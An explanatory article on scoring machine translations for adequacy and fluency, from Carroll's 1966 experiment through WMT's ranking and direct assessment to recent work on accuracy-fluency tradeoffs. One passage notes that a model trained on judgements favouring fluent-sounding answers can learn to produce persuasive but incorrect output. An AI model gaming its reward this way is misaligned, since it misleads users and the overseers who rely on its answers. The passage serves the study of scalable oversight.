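# Adequacy and fluency in machine translation evaluation, and what they teach about judging AI outputs

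## What do adequacy and fluency mean, and why are they scored apart?

Machine translation is translating text from one human language into another by computer. Since the 1960s, evaluators have often given each translation two scores, one for adequacy and one for fluency. Adequacy is how fully and correctly the translation conveys the meaning of the original text. Fluency is how grammatical and natural the translation is in its own language, regardless of what the original says. Some papers use "accuracy" or "fidelity" for adequacy, and "naturalness" or "intelligibility" for fluency.

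Take a German instruction from a hospital ward: "Der Patient soll vor der Operation kein Aspirin einnehmen." The original text is called the source. A reference is a trusted human translation that evaluators keep for comparison, in this case "The patient should not take aspirin before surgery." Evaluators usually score one segment at a time. NIST (2005), the US standards institute, which ran a series of translation tests, defined a segment as a cohesive span of text, typically one sentence. Suppose four systems translate the German segment:

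| Translation | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Before the operation the patient is to avoid aspirin | Good | Good |
| The patient should take aspirin before surgery | Bad | Good |
| The patient shall before the operation no aspirin take | Good | Bad |
| The patient target before operation an aspirin takes | Bad | Bad |

"The patient should take aspirin before surgery" differs from the reference by one missing word, and a nurse who followed it would raise the patient's risk of bleeding. A reader with no German and no reference can see that the two clumsy versions are faulty, but has no grounds for preferring "is to avoid aspirin" to "should take aspirin". A single mark for overall quality would not help the hospital much, because a system could get a middling mark for writing awkward but reliable English or for writing smooth English that sometimes drops a "not".

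The psychologists Miller and Beebe-Center (1956) argued in *Some Psychological Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Translations* that a translation should be judged by how far it preserves the exact meaning of the original. But they noted that meaning had no accepted definition, so evaluators would have to settle for more modest procedures, such as polling several competent judges or comparing the translation with one of known excellence.

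### Carroll's experiment

Ten years later John B. Carroll, a psychologist at Harvard, worked out such a procedure in detail. He sat on the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US government had set up in 1964 to assess the field. The committee's sceptical 1966 report led to steep cuts in American funding for machine translation. An appendix to the report briefly describes Carroll's experiment, and the full account, *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966), appeared in a journal the same year.

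Carroll started from two properties, intelligibility and fidelity, and treated them as independent in principle, since a translation could read perfectly and still contradict its source. Later evaluators call fidelity "adequacy", a word Carroll used for the two properties together. Intelligibility is close to fluency but not identical. The upper part of Carroll's intelligibility scale separates good style from slightly worse style, while the lower part is about whether a reader can work out any meaning at all.

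Carroll used six English translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, *Machine and Thought*. Three were by humans, one published and supposedly careful and the other two dictated quickly. Computer programs produced the other three. Carroll drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in total. Each rater saw every sentence once, out of context, in one of the six translations. Eighteen raters were Harvard science undergraduates who knew no Russian. Another eighteen read Russian well, and most of them were graduate students or teachers of the language. Three raters from each group scored each translation of each sentence.

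Raters first scored intelligibility on a nine-point scale, seeing only the English translation. A 9 meant that the sentence read like ordinary text, and a 5 meant that its general idea emerged "only after considerable study". They then scored fidelity indirectly, by rereading the translation, looking at the original, and rating how much the original added to what the translation had conveyed. Carroll called this score informativeness. A 1 meant that the original added nothing, and raters had to give a 9 whenever it reversed the translation's meaning, so a high score meant low fidelity. Instead of the original, raters who didn't know Russian saw a careful English translation that two Harvard Slavicists had made for the experiment. Such a translation was later called a reference. Carroll had planned to use the published translation, but dropped it after finding misleading passages.

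Carroll reported these mean intelligibility scores from the raters without Russian:

| Translation | Mean intelligibility (maximum 9) |
|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, dictated | 8.21 |
| Human, dictated by another translator | 7.36 |
| Machine, program B | 5.72 |
| Machine, program A | 5.50 |
| Machine, program C | 4.73 |

Every human translation scored significantly above every machine translation. The informativeness averages were almost a mirror image of the intelligibility averages, so the translations that read best were also the most faithful. Reading times followed the same pattern, with machine translations taking about twice as long to read as human ones. Carroll concluded that, for practical purposes, evaluators could skip fidelity and ask clever readers how intelligible the sentences were.

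Some of that agreement was probably built into the method, because a rater who understood nothing from a translation will find the original very informative, whatever the translator got right. The near-perfect correlation also held only for averages over many sentences. Carroll's rule of thumb was that the two scores for a sentence add up to about 10, and the aspirin versions show where the rule fails. "Before the operation the patient is to avoid aspirin" would get something like 9 for intelligibility and 1 for informativeness. The clumsy but correct version might get 6 and 2, and the garbled one 2 and 9, so both totals are fairly near 10. "The patient should take aspirin before surgery" would get 9 and 9, a total of 18.

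Carroll printed a milder case from the data. The Russian sentence means that by no means every machine may be called an automaton. The published human translation was "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton", which raters who knew no Russian scored at 8.33 for intelligibility and 5.67 for informativeness. One of the programs produced "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine", which scored 7.00 and 2.00. The program's sentence reads worse than the human translator's fluent mistranslation but is closer to the Russian.

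Carroll trusted the ratings from people who knew no Russian more than those from bilinguals. The raters who knew no Russian were more like the people who would actually use the translations, agreed with one another more closely, and gave scores that separated the six translations somewhat better. Knowing Russian also helped the bilinguals understand bad English. One program produced "give/let at present right/law call given/data mechanism by automatic machine". The raters without Russian gave this sentence 3.67 and the bilinguals gave it 6.33, presumably because the bilinguals could reconstruct the Russian behind it.

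This preference was reasonable for the translations of 1966. The raters without Russian judged fidelity against a reference, so they were not guessing about meaning. When they scored intelligibility alone, the machine errors of the time were mostly plain to see. The ALPAC report (Pierce, Carroll and colleagues, 1966) reproduced a count by the consultancy Arthur D. Little of 7,573 corrections that editors had made to machine translations of scientific Russian. Missing words accounted for 35% of them, wrong words for 26%, wrong word order for 13%, and unresolved or wrongly offered alternatives such as "right/law" for 12%. About 4% more were Russian words left in the English. A reader can miss a wrong word but will notice most of the other faults, so text that had lost its meaning generally looked damaged.

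That was true of the programs of the 1960s, but not of translation in general. Once systems could write good English whether or not they had the meaning right, intelligibility scores became a much weaker indicator of fidelity, and later studies found that fluent errors often mislead readers who don't have the source. Carroll had allowed for something like this. He advised evaluators to collect both scores when a translator or program might be prone to unfaithful translations, and to watch for sums that stray from 10.

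### The ARPA evaluations and the five-point scales

The two scores became routine in the 1990s, partly because they were quicker to collect than expert judgments. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (also known as DARPA), was funding three very different systems for translating French, Spanish and Japanese into English, and needed to compare them. *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, by White, O'Connell and Carlson, describes the first attempt, in 1992, which combined a multiple-choice comprehension test with a panel of three professional translators for each language, who marked errors against the source. The panel needed 26 minutes per passage. Nine raters who didn't need to know the source languages tried a quicker method on the same translations. They took 11 minutes per passage to rate adequacy against a human translation and four to rate fluency. White and colleagues also measured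 how sensitive each method was to differences between systems, by dividing the variance between systems by the variance within each system's scores. Adequacy ratings reached 4.1 and fluency ratings 3.3, against 2.2 for the expert panel.

The 1993 evaluation adopted the cheaper method, with eleven native English speakers as raters. They scored fluency first, sentence by sentence, from 1 to 5. For adequacy, they then read an expert translation cut into fragments, mostly 5 to 20 words long, and scored how much of each fragment's meaning appeared in the system's translation. The comprehension questions came last so that they would not influence the ratings.

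In the French results, adequacy and fluency ranked two systems differently. White and O'Connell, in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*, compared Candide, an experimental IBM system that had learned from Canadian parliamentary records, with the commercial system Systran, both running without human help. On a scale from 0 to 1, Candide scored higher on fluency (.580 to .540) but lower on adequacy (.670 to .743) and comprehension (.729 to .813). A buyer who went by fluency alone would have picked the system that conveyed less. The fluency gap is small and could be noise, but Candide relied on a statistical model of which English word sequences are likely, so an advantage in fluency without one in adequacy is about what one would expect.

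In 1994 the programme expanded to include 14 production systems as well as the research systems, and scored adequacy, fluency and informativeness. Informativeness was now the name of the comprehension test, so a high score was good, whereas for Carroll a high score was bad. In *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994) described a method that had changed since 1991 as the evaluators learned which properties were worth measuring.

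NIST's later tests inherited the approach, and the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), a centre that produces language data for research, wrote the scales for them. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, who called this the most widely used way of evaluating translations by hand, gave the wording as follows:

| Score | Adequacy: how much of the reference's meaning the translation expresses | Fluency, for translation into English |
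|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Flawless English |
| 4 | Most | Good English |
| 3 | Much | Non-native English |
| 2 | Little | Disfluent English |
| 1 | None | Incomprehensible |

Under NIST's plan for 2005, the judges were native speakers of American English who worked only in English. They scored fluency without seeing the source or the reference. They scored adequacy by comparing the translation with the reference, so the standard adequacy score could be no more reliable than the reference itself. In *Linguistic Resources in Support of Various Evaluation Metrics*, Cieri, Strassel and colleagues described the LDC's judges as typically college students with limited training, who took about one minute per segment for fluency and two for adequacy.

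The adequacy labels also measure how much meaning is preserved, which makes them poorly suited to some errors. "The patient should take aspirin before surgery" preserves the patient, the drug and the timing. A rater who takes the scale literally could answer "Most" and give it a 4, where Carroll's rule would have required the worst possible mark. According to Callison-Burch and colleagues, judges had no instructions on how to quantify meaning. Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, had given their volunteers only similar labels. Some later researchers added guidance. The rater instructions in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) kept the five points but warned about sentences that are almost correct except for a missing or reversed crucial word, such as "convicted"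 for "acquitted".

Adequacy scores can also miss invented content, because a translation can express all of the reference's meaning and still add a false claim. Cieri and colleagues counted added information as a failure of adequacy. The four-point scale in *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025), a study of systems that turn formal diagrams of meaning into sentences, accounts for additions by defining "Most" as a little information missing or added. Raters in that study judged fluency and adequacy in separate surveys, so the division is still in use after the translation programmes that made it standard have ended.

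The LDC scales were based on the assumption that a disfluent translation might still contain all the information in the source. Callison-Burch and colleagues accepted this reasoning but suspected that people cannot separate adequacy from fluency in practice. Agreement between raters was low on both scales.

Fluency ratings have since spread to chatbots. *MENLO* (2025), a project on the quality of AI responses in 47 languages, has a five-point fluency rubric that covers logical flow and wordiness as well as grammar. A chatbot's answer usually has no source text to check it against, so the nearest thing to adequacy is correctness. Developers often train a reward model on human or AI judgements, then use its scores to train another model. If those judgements favour answers that merely read well, the second model can learn to produce such answers. This problem is hard to study on questions where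 nobody can establish the right answer, because nobody can tell which judges were fooled. The same difficulty affects research on scalable oversight, the methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge reliably unaided. Translation is a useful test case because someone who reads only English is in the position of the unaided judge, while a bilingual expert can usually establish whether the meaning is right and so measure how often the other judge went wrong.

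## Can raters judge meaning and fluency separately?

In 2007 the organisers of the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly competition between translation systems, ran a large test of the two scales. WMT later became a conference and kept the abbreviation. Callison-Burch and colleagues recruited more than 100 people, including members of the competing research groups, who made over 81,000 judgements in 330 hours of work. The translations were between English and Czech, French, German or Spanish. On each screen a rater saw the source, a reference and up to five systems' translations.

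The raters used three methods. They gave translations five-point scores for adequacy and fluency, they ranked translations of whole sentences from best to worst, and they ranked translations of highlighted phrases. Some items went to several raters, and some came back to the same rater later, so the organisers could measure consistency with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

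A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two raters gave a translation the same adequacy score 38% of the time. Raters guessing at random on a five-point scale would agree 20% of the time, so kappa is (0.38 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.23.

| Method | Kappa between raters | Kappa for one rater, twice |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Adequacy score | 0.23 | 0.47 |
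| Fluency scores, converted to better, worse or equal | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Adequacy scores, converted to better, worse or equal | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Ranking sentences | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Ranking phrases | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Ranking sentences did better than scoring them, but only modestly when compared with the converted scores, which is the fair comparison. Ranking was also faster, taking 20 seconds per sentence, compared with 26 for the two scores.

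The other finding was that adequacy and fluency scores were correlated, which led Callison-Burch and colleagues to write that the distinction "might be false". Their evidence for this was limited, because the published correlations compare systems' rankings by average adequacy with their rankings by average fluency, in 12 comparisons of five to eight systems each. The correlations range from 0.71 to 1.00 and average 0.89, but they don't show whether a rater who gave a particular sentence a 5 for fluency also gave it a 5 for adequacy. Scores can correlate differently across systems than among translations of one segment.

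The average scores also give some evidence that raters judged meaning and fluency separately. Saarland University's system, usually the weakest, scored higher on fluency than on adequacy in all ten comparisons it entered, by as much as 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other systems had no such consistent gap, so the raters probably noticed at least some difference between how fluently that system wrote and how much meaning it kept.

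### Three explanations for the correlation

Of the possible explanations, evaluators worry most about a halo effect, in which one good impression raises ratings of other qualities. A rater who reads a fluent sentence may be more likely to believe that its meaning is right.

But adequacy and fluency would correlate even if every rater separated them perfectly, because weak systems tend to fail at both. Denkowski and Lavie, in *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation*, noted that raters can get little meaning out of very disfluent text. A translation also has to be nearly fluent to convey everything, since small changes in word order or word endings can change the meaning. In 2012 Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation*, added that psychologists treat a high correlation between two related measures as evidence that the measures are valid.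 By that standard, the WMT result supports the validity of adequacy and fluency ratings.

Vague instructions are a third candidate. The adequacy scale leaves raters to decide for themselves how to mark a reversed meaning, as in the aspirin example, and Denkowski and Lavie put the low kappas down partly to such cases. Vagueness explains the correlation only if raters fill the gap in the instructions with their general impression of the sentence, and in that case it makes a halo effect worse. (Later schemes such as MQM try to reduce the guesswork by having annotators mark individual errors.)

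An experiment could distinguish these explanations by changing one property at a time. For example, evaluators could change "Before the operation the patient is to avoid aspirin" to "Before operation patient is to avoid the aspirin", which is less fluent but still easy to understand. If adequacy scores fall, raters are marking down the meaning because of the grammar, which is a halo effect. If the correlation comes only from bad systems failing at both, adequacy scores should not change. To test the instructions, evaluators could give new raters the same texts with explicit rules, such as always giving an adequacy score of 1 to a translation that reverses an instruction. If vague instructions were the problem, raters should agree more and the two scales should be less correlated.

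The 2007 study included no such test. Graham and colleagues pointed out that raters had scored adequacy and fluency at the same time, which could have inflated the correlation. They proposed collecting the two scores on separate occasions. That would stop raters from copying one score to the other, but it wouldn't remove the halo effect entirely, because someone judging adequacy still sees how fluent the translation is.

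### Ranking, which asked for neither

WMT didn't run the experiment either. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2008), in *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation*, dropped the two scales as slow and inconsistent, and sentence ranking became the main method. The instruction to rank each translation "from Best to Worst relative to the other choices" mentioned neither meaning nor fluency, so each rater decided how to weigh a clumsy sentence against an inaccurate one.

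In the 2007 data, sentence rankings matched the fluency scores slightly better than the adequacy scores, which is a hint of how raters weighed meaning and fluency. The published correlations average 0.83 for fluency and 0.79 for adequacy over the 12 comparisons, and fluency had the higher correlation in nine of them. Each comparison had so few systems that the difference could be due to chance. Still, it doesn't support the hope that people asked for an overall preference will put meaning first.

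The gain in agreement didn't last. Kappa between raters was 0.37 in 2007 and 2008 and 0.32 in 2009. It rose to 0.44 in 2010, then fell to 0.38 in 2011 and 0.28 in 2012, about the same as for the converted adequacy and fluency scores. Denkowski and Lavie attributed the early decline to a growing number of similar systems. They also described choices with no obvious answer, such as when one system mistranslates a word, another drops it and a third leaves it in the source language. Raters order these inconsistently, and if they all give up and call it a tie, agreement rises but the evaluators learn nothing. Graham and colleagues doubted whether anyone knew why ranking had looked better, since WMT had switched from two questions to one and from scores to comparisons at the same time.

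A ranking also can't show how much better one translation is than another, or whether this year's systems beat those of five years ago.

### Direct assessment

By 2013, Graham and colleagues had a replacement, later known as direct assessment. *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) used it to compare WMT's best systems from 2007 and 2012, and estimated an average improvement of about 10 points out of 100.

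Direct assessment brought adequacy and fluency back as separate tasks. Raters recruited online saw one translation at a time and marked how far they agreed with a statement, on a 100-point scale with no numbers showing. For fluency, they saw no reference and rated the statement "the text is fluent English". For adequacy, they saw a reference in gray and the translation in black, and rated the statement "the black text adequately expresses the meaning of the gray text". They never saw the source. An adequacy rating took 18 seconds on average, and a fluency rating took 13.

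Paying strangers for quick ratings attracts people who click at random, so Graham and colleagues included ten deliberately damaged translations in each batch of 100. To damage fluency, they inserted duplicate words, which harm meaning less than deletions do. To damage adequacy, they deleted a run of words. They discarded the ratings of anyone who didn't reliably score the damaged versions lower, which removed 42% of the fluency raters and 48% of the adequacy raters. Asking for adequacy ratings of the sentences with duplicate words would have come close to the missing test for a halo effect, in which poor fluency lowers adequacy ratings.

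Careful raters still use a 100-point scale differently, so direct assessment standardises each rater's scores. The standardised score, or z-score, is

z = (x − m) / s

where x is the raw score, m is that rater's average and s is the standard deviation of that rater's scores, which measures how widely they spread. Suppose a harsh rater scores translation A and a lenient rater scores translation B:

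| | Rater's average | Standard deviation | Raw score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation A, harsh rater | 40 | 10 | 55 | +1.5 |
| Translation B, lenient rater | 80 | 10 | 75 | −0.5 |

B has the higher raw score, but A has the higher z-score because it scored better relative to its rater's usual scores. Evaluators then average the z-scores over many raters and segments to get a score for each system. This comparison is fair only if both raters saw translations of similar quality. If the rater who seemed lenient had a better batch, standardising removes a real difference in quality.

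WMT tried direct assessment in 2016, using adequacy for the ranking and fluency mainly to break ties. In 2017 it made direct assessment the official method and kept only the adequacy question. One likely reason is the time raters spent on fluency. It took about two-fifths of the rating time in the 2014 timings, and a score that only breaks ties seldom changes a ranking. One could also argue that a fully adequate translation has to be fluent anyway. Graham and colleagues accepted this in 2012 for perfect translations, but warned that one can infer very little about fluency from a middling adequacy score.

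The objection to asking raters only about accuracy is that their answers turn into scores for overall quality. A rater who finds a translation accurate but ugly can register the ugliness only by lowering the accuracy score. Some will ignore it and some will take off 20 points, and without fluency scores nobody can tell how many did which. Researchers also read the results as overall quality. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defined parity by human judgements of translation quality, but its question to raters was how accurately a text conveyed "the semantics of the source text". The scores left out style if the raters answered that question literally, and otherwise included it in some unknown proportion.

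In direct assessment, a second round of ratings gives almost the same scores as the first. Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, acknowledged that both rounds could still "be biased in the same way". High agreement is good evidence that raters were paying attention, and a high correlation between scales, such as Carroll found in 1966, is expected if the properties are related. Neither shows that raters measured what the question asked about. If every rater added ten adequacy points for smooth prose, they would agree more closely than before, and the z-scores would still contain the bonus.

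### Does the reference sway the raters?

Raters can also be influenced in the same way by the reference translation they see. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) took 100 machine translations from Chinese, each with four professional reference translations. They chose sentences whose references varied widely in how similar they were to the machine translation, so that any bias would be easy to see. Twenty native English speakers, in four groups of five, scored all 100 for adequacy on a five-point scale, and each group saw a different reference. Another five people, who read Chinese, used the source text instead.

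The four groups' average scores for the same translations ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. One translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you". The group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it 3.4 on average, while the other groups, whose references were freer (such as "But you can't choose that"), gave it between 2.0 and 2.8. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.197 for pairs of raters with the same reference and 0.163 for pairs with different ones. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases raters, and recommended judging translations against the source.

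Ma and colleagues reanalysed the data and disagreed. The difference in kappa had looked significant only because of errors in the confidence intervals, and the corrected intervals overlap. They also argued that the gap of 0.76 between group averages proved nothing, since individual raters with the same reference differed by as much as 0.97.

The correction to the kappas seems right, but the argument about averages is weaker. An average over five raters should vary much less than one rater's average. Judging by how much individual raters varied within each group, the four group averages would typically differ by around 0.3 if the references had no effect. So the references probably did shift the scores, unless some groups happened to be stricter than others. But similar wording doesn't seem to explain the shift, because the group that gave the highest scores had the reference least like the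 machine translations according to BLEU, an automatic measure of word overlap.

Ma and colleagues then ran a better test, in which professional translators corrected each machine translation, seeing only the source and the machine's version. Raters using direct assessment scored the translations twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against the corrected version, which should differ from the machine's version only where there was a real error. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.89 for the Chinese sentences and 0.85 for 70 translations from English into Spanish. The correlations for BLEU, which is known to favour wording close to the reference, were only 0.40 and 0.59. With at least 15 ratings per translation, direct assessment showed no sign of a large general bias.

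Each set had one clear exception. A Chinese sentence got an unfairly low score because the reference was wrong. In the Spanish set, the system translated "a straightforward man" as "un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), while the reference used "un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Both are acceptable, but they don't mean the same thing, so raters who compared them marked the system down. Adding more raters would not have helped in either case.

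Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that, in principle, only the source can determine what a translation should mean. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could be either man's. If the reference translation makes it Mohan's, raters still have no good reason to penalise a translation that makes it Ravi's.

Judging against the source takes bilingual raters, who are scarcer and, as Carroll found, sometimes too good at guessing what bad English was meant to say. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) nevertheless describes source-based judgments as more reliable overall. In 2019, WMT raters worked from the source for translations from English into German and Russian, but still used a reference for German into English. For German into English, they scored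 a human translation alongside the machine translations, and *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) raised the possibility that it lost marks for differing from the reference, which was another human translation.

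## Do accuracy and naturalness conflict?

The 2007 WMT correlations compared systems' average scores. But a translator choosing between two wordings of one sentence needs to know whether the wording that keeps more of the meaning also reads better. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) argued in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* that it usually reads worse, even in collections where adequacy (which they call accuracy) and fluency rise together.

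Simpson's paradox is a pattern in which a relationship in pooled data disappears or reverses inside the groups that make up the data. These invented scores out of 100 show how it could arise in translation:

| Source sentence | Translation | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report | A | 90 | 98 |
| Weather report | B | 94 | 94 |
| Weather report | C | 98 | 90 |
| Legal clause | D | 50 | 58 |
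| Legal clause | E | 54 | 54 |
| Legal clause | F | 58 | 50 |

Among the translations of each source sentence, fluency falls by as much as adequacy rises, so the correlation is −1. Across all six translations it is 0.95, because the weather report is easy to translate and the legal clause is hard. Both figures are correct. A translator deciding between D and F needs the first, but the second is more useful to a reader who doesn't have the source and wants to know whether a sentence that reads well is likely to be right.

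### Measuring the two with probabilities

Lim and colleagues first used a translation model's probabilities instead of human ratings. For a source x and a translation y, they represented fluency by p(y), the probability of y as text in the target language, and adequacy by p(x|y), the probability of the source given the translation. A translation that drops a detail could have come from more sources, so the actual source becomes less probable. For example, "The patient should take aspirin before surgery" is a likely English sentence, but a German sentence forbidding aspirin is an unlikely source for it.

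They estimated both probabilities with NLLB-200, an open translation model, for three collections:

| Collection | Source segments | Average translations per segment | Correlation over the whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of human translators, 13 language pairs | 399 | 10.9 | 0.625 |
| Russian learner translators | 1,079 | 10.5 | 0.685 |
| WMT systems, 2020 to 2023 | 11,219 | 9.9 | 0.675 |

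Among translations of the same segment, most correlations were negative in all three collections. They were also significantly lower than the correlations Lim and colleagues found after shuffling the scores among a segment's translations.

The positive correlations in the table are probably due in part to length. Each extra word makes a text less probable, so long sentences tend to have low values of both p(x|y) and p(y), however good the translation. The negative correlations need a closer look, because a rule of probability makes them likely. Bayes' rule, in logarithms, is

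log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of the translation given the source, which is what a translation model normally computes. For a single source, log p(x) is the same whatever the translation. Suppose it is −20, and two candidate translations both have a log p(y|x) of −5. Then adequacy, log p(x|y), and fluency, log p(y), must add up to −25 for each candidate. If the first has an adequacy of −10 and a fluency of −15, and the second has a higher fluency of −12, the second must have a lower adequacy of −13. Among candidates with equal p(y|x), any gain in fluency therefore comes with an equal loss in adequacy, so the correlation between them is −1.

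The correlation can be negative even when candidates differ in p(y|x), as real ones do. By the same equation, it is negative whenever the variance of log p(y|x) is smaller than the sum of the variances of log p(x|y) and log p(y). Competent translators and systems mostly produce translations that are fairly probable given the source, which keeps the variance of log p(y|x) small. Lim and colleagues made a similar argument and checked it with a simulation that used random numbers in place of sentences and translations. Most of the simulated sentences also showed the tradeoff, so it can arise even in data that has nothing to do with language.

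The model's estimates don't obey Bayes' rule exactly, because the model produces the three probabilities separately. Lim and colleagues give figures for German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book". Rearranging the equation gives the log p(x) that each row implies:

| Translation | Adequacy, log p(x given y) | Fluency, log p(y) | log p(y given x) | Implied log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
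| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | −10.81 | −56.0 | −10.31 | −56.5 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | −6.13 | −64.0 | −12.13 | −58.0 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | −6.44 | −70.0 | −14.75 | −61.7 |

The last column should be constant, since the source is the same in each row, but it ranges from about −49 to −62 over all eight translations that Lim and colleagues list. So the negative correlations weren't mathematically guaranteed, and sufficiently inconsistent estimates could have hidden them. But we would expect them from almost any set of decent translations, and they are weak evidence that a human reader would notice a conflict.

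### What the human ratings add

Human ratings of adequacy and fluency are better evidence because no equation forces them to trade off. Two of the collections had ratings based on marked errors. For the WMT translations, Lim and colleagues used MQM annotations, which record the type and severity of each error. Each translation started with 25 points for adequacy and 25 for fluency, and lost 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one.

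Most correlations within a segment were again negative. The correlation over the whole WMT collection was 0.392, so the ratings there show Simpson's paradox. The correlation for the Russian learners was −0.085, which Lim and colleagues treat as no correlation. They suggest the scores had too little room to vary, since 63.5% of the learners' sentences received full marks for fluency and 70.6% for adequacy.

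The refund sentence shows such a tradeoff. "Ich gab" (I gave) is natural but less exact than "issued", and scored 23 for adequacy and 25 for fluency. "Ich stellte ... aus" has the exact verb, but in a tense that Germans mostly reserve for formal writing, and scored 25 for adequacy and 23 for fluency. The version with "habe ... ausgestellt" scored 24.3 and 24.7, so a translator could come close to the best score on both measures.

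The way annotators record errors may also create some of the tradeoff. Each marked error has one type, so a phrase that is both clumsy and misleading may lower a translation's adequacy score or its fluency score, but not both. Suppose a sentence has three translations, one perfect, one with a minor adequacy error and one with a minor fluency error. Their adequacy and fluency scores correlate at −0.5, even if the two errors are equally awkward and equally misleading. Comparing the results with shuffled scores doesn't remove this problem, because shuffling can put both errors on the same translation, which the annotators' habits may prevent.

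The human ratings also don't confirm the explanation based on probabilities. If both methods measured the same conflict, segments with a strong tradeoff by one method should have a strong tradeoff by the other, but the correlation was 0.003 for the Russian learners and 0.022 for WMT. The simulation had suggested that improbable source sentences would have stronger tradeoffs. That held for the model's probabilities but not for the human ratings.

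### Naturalness as a property of a whole system

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, looked for a conflict at the level of whole translation systems. They adapted a 2018 theory by Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli, which says that when data such as images are reconstructed, the version closest to the original is not always the most realistic.

In their theory, a system's accuracy is its average score on some metric that compares its translations with the source, a reference or both. Naturalness depends on the translations alone. Let R be the distribution of ordinary text in the target language, such as German newspaper articles, and let Q be the distribution of everything the system writes when it translates many texts. Then

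N = −D(Q, R)

where D is a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical. The highest possible naturalness is 0. At that point, nobody could reliably tell a pile of the system's translations from a pile of ordinary text. A single sentence has no naturalness score in this theory. A system that ignored the source and printed random newspaper sentences would be perfectly natural and useless.

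Flamich and colleagues then define A(N) as the highest accuracy that any system can reach if its naturalness is at least N. They prove two things about it:

- A(N) never increases as N increases. Raising the required naturalness disqualifies some systems and admits no new ones, so the best remaining system can't be more accurate than before.
- A(N) is concave if D is convex in its first argument, Q. Convexity means that a mixture of two systems' outputs is no further from ordinary text than the two systems are on average. Suppose someone flips a coin for each text to decide which of two systems translates it. The combined system has the average of their accuracies and at least the average of their naturalness, so the curve can't dip below a straight line between any two of its points. As a result, each further step towards perfect naturalness costs at least as much accuracy as the previous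 step of the same size.

Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", in which "Lehrerin" means a female teacher. The natural English translation, "My teacher is nice", leaves out the teacher's sex, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd.

To connect the example to the curve, suppose English speakers who mention a teacher who is a woman write "female teacher" 5% of the time and "teacher" otherwise. A system translates many sentences about a "Lehrerin". Each translation gets 1 point for accuracy if it states the teacher's sex and 0 if it doesn't. D is the difference between the system's share of "female teacher" and the usual 5%.

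| How often the system writes "female teacher" | Accuracy | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −0.95 |

In this case A(N) = 0.05 − N, a straight line (which counts as concave) that falls as N rises. The example also shows why naturalness is a property of the system, since one "female teacher" is unremarkable but a thousand in a row would look strange.

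The conflict in this example depends on a strict definition of accuracy. Flamich and colleagues say they know of no metric that explicitly checks for such distinctions. Gain and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge adequacy both by the source and by what the target language can naturally express. They discuss the opposite case, in which English leaves out a person's gender and the target language has to state it. If evaluators applied their standard to this example, "My teacher is nice" could get full marks, and the conflict would disappear. In a longer text, the next sentence might also supply the missing gender with a "she".

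### Does the theorem prove a conflict?

The theorem alone does not prove that accuracy and naturalness conflict, because a flat line also never increases and is concave. If A(N) were flat, a system could be both perfectly natural and as accurate as possible. Proving a strict conflict also requires showing that no system with the highest possible accuracy produces outputs that match ordinary text.

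Flamich and colleagues argue that accuracy and naturalness conflict. The outputs of the most accurate system depend on which texts people give it and which language they come from, but the standard for natural German should not depend on whether someone is translating from English or Japanese. It would therefore be a remarkable coincidence if the system's outputs matched that standard exactly.

They also prove a related result for the case where the standard is human translations instead of text originally written in the target language. If people can translate the same source in more than one way, the system that scores best on a metric may happen to match the distribution of human translations for one set of texts, but it can't do so for every slightly different set. Roughly, a system can maximise its average score by always choosing one best translation, while human translators vary.

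The argument against an exact match is convincing, but it doesn't show that the mismatch is large enough to matter. Flamich and colleagues themselves expect the tradeoff to be mild between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and stronger between German and Japanese.

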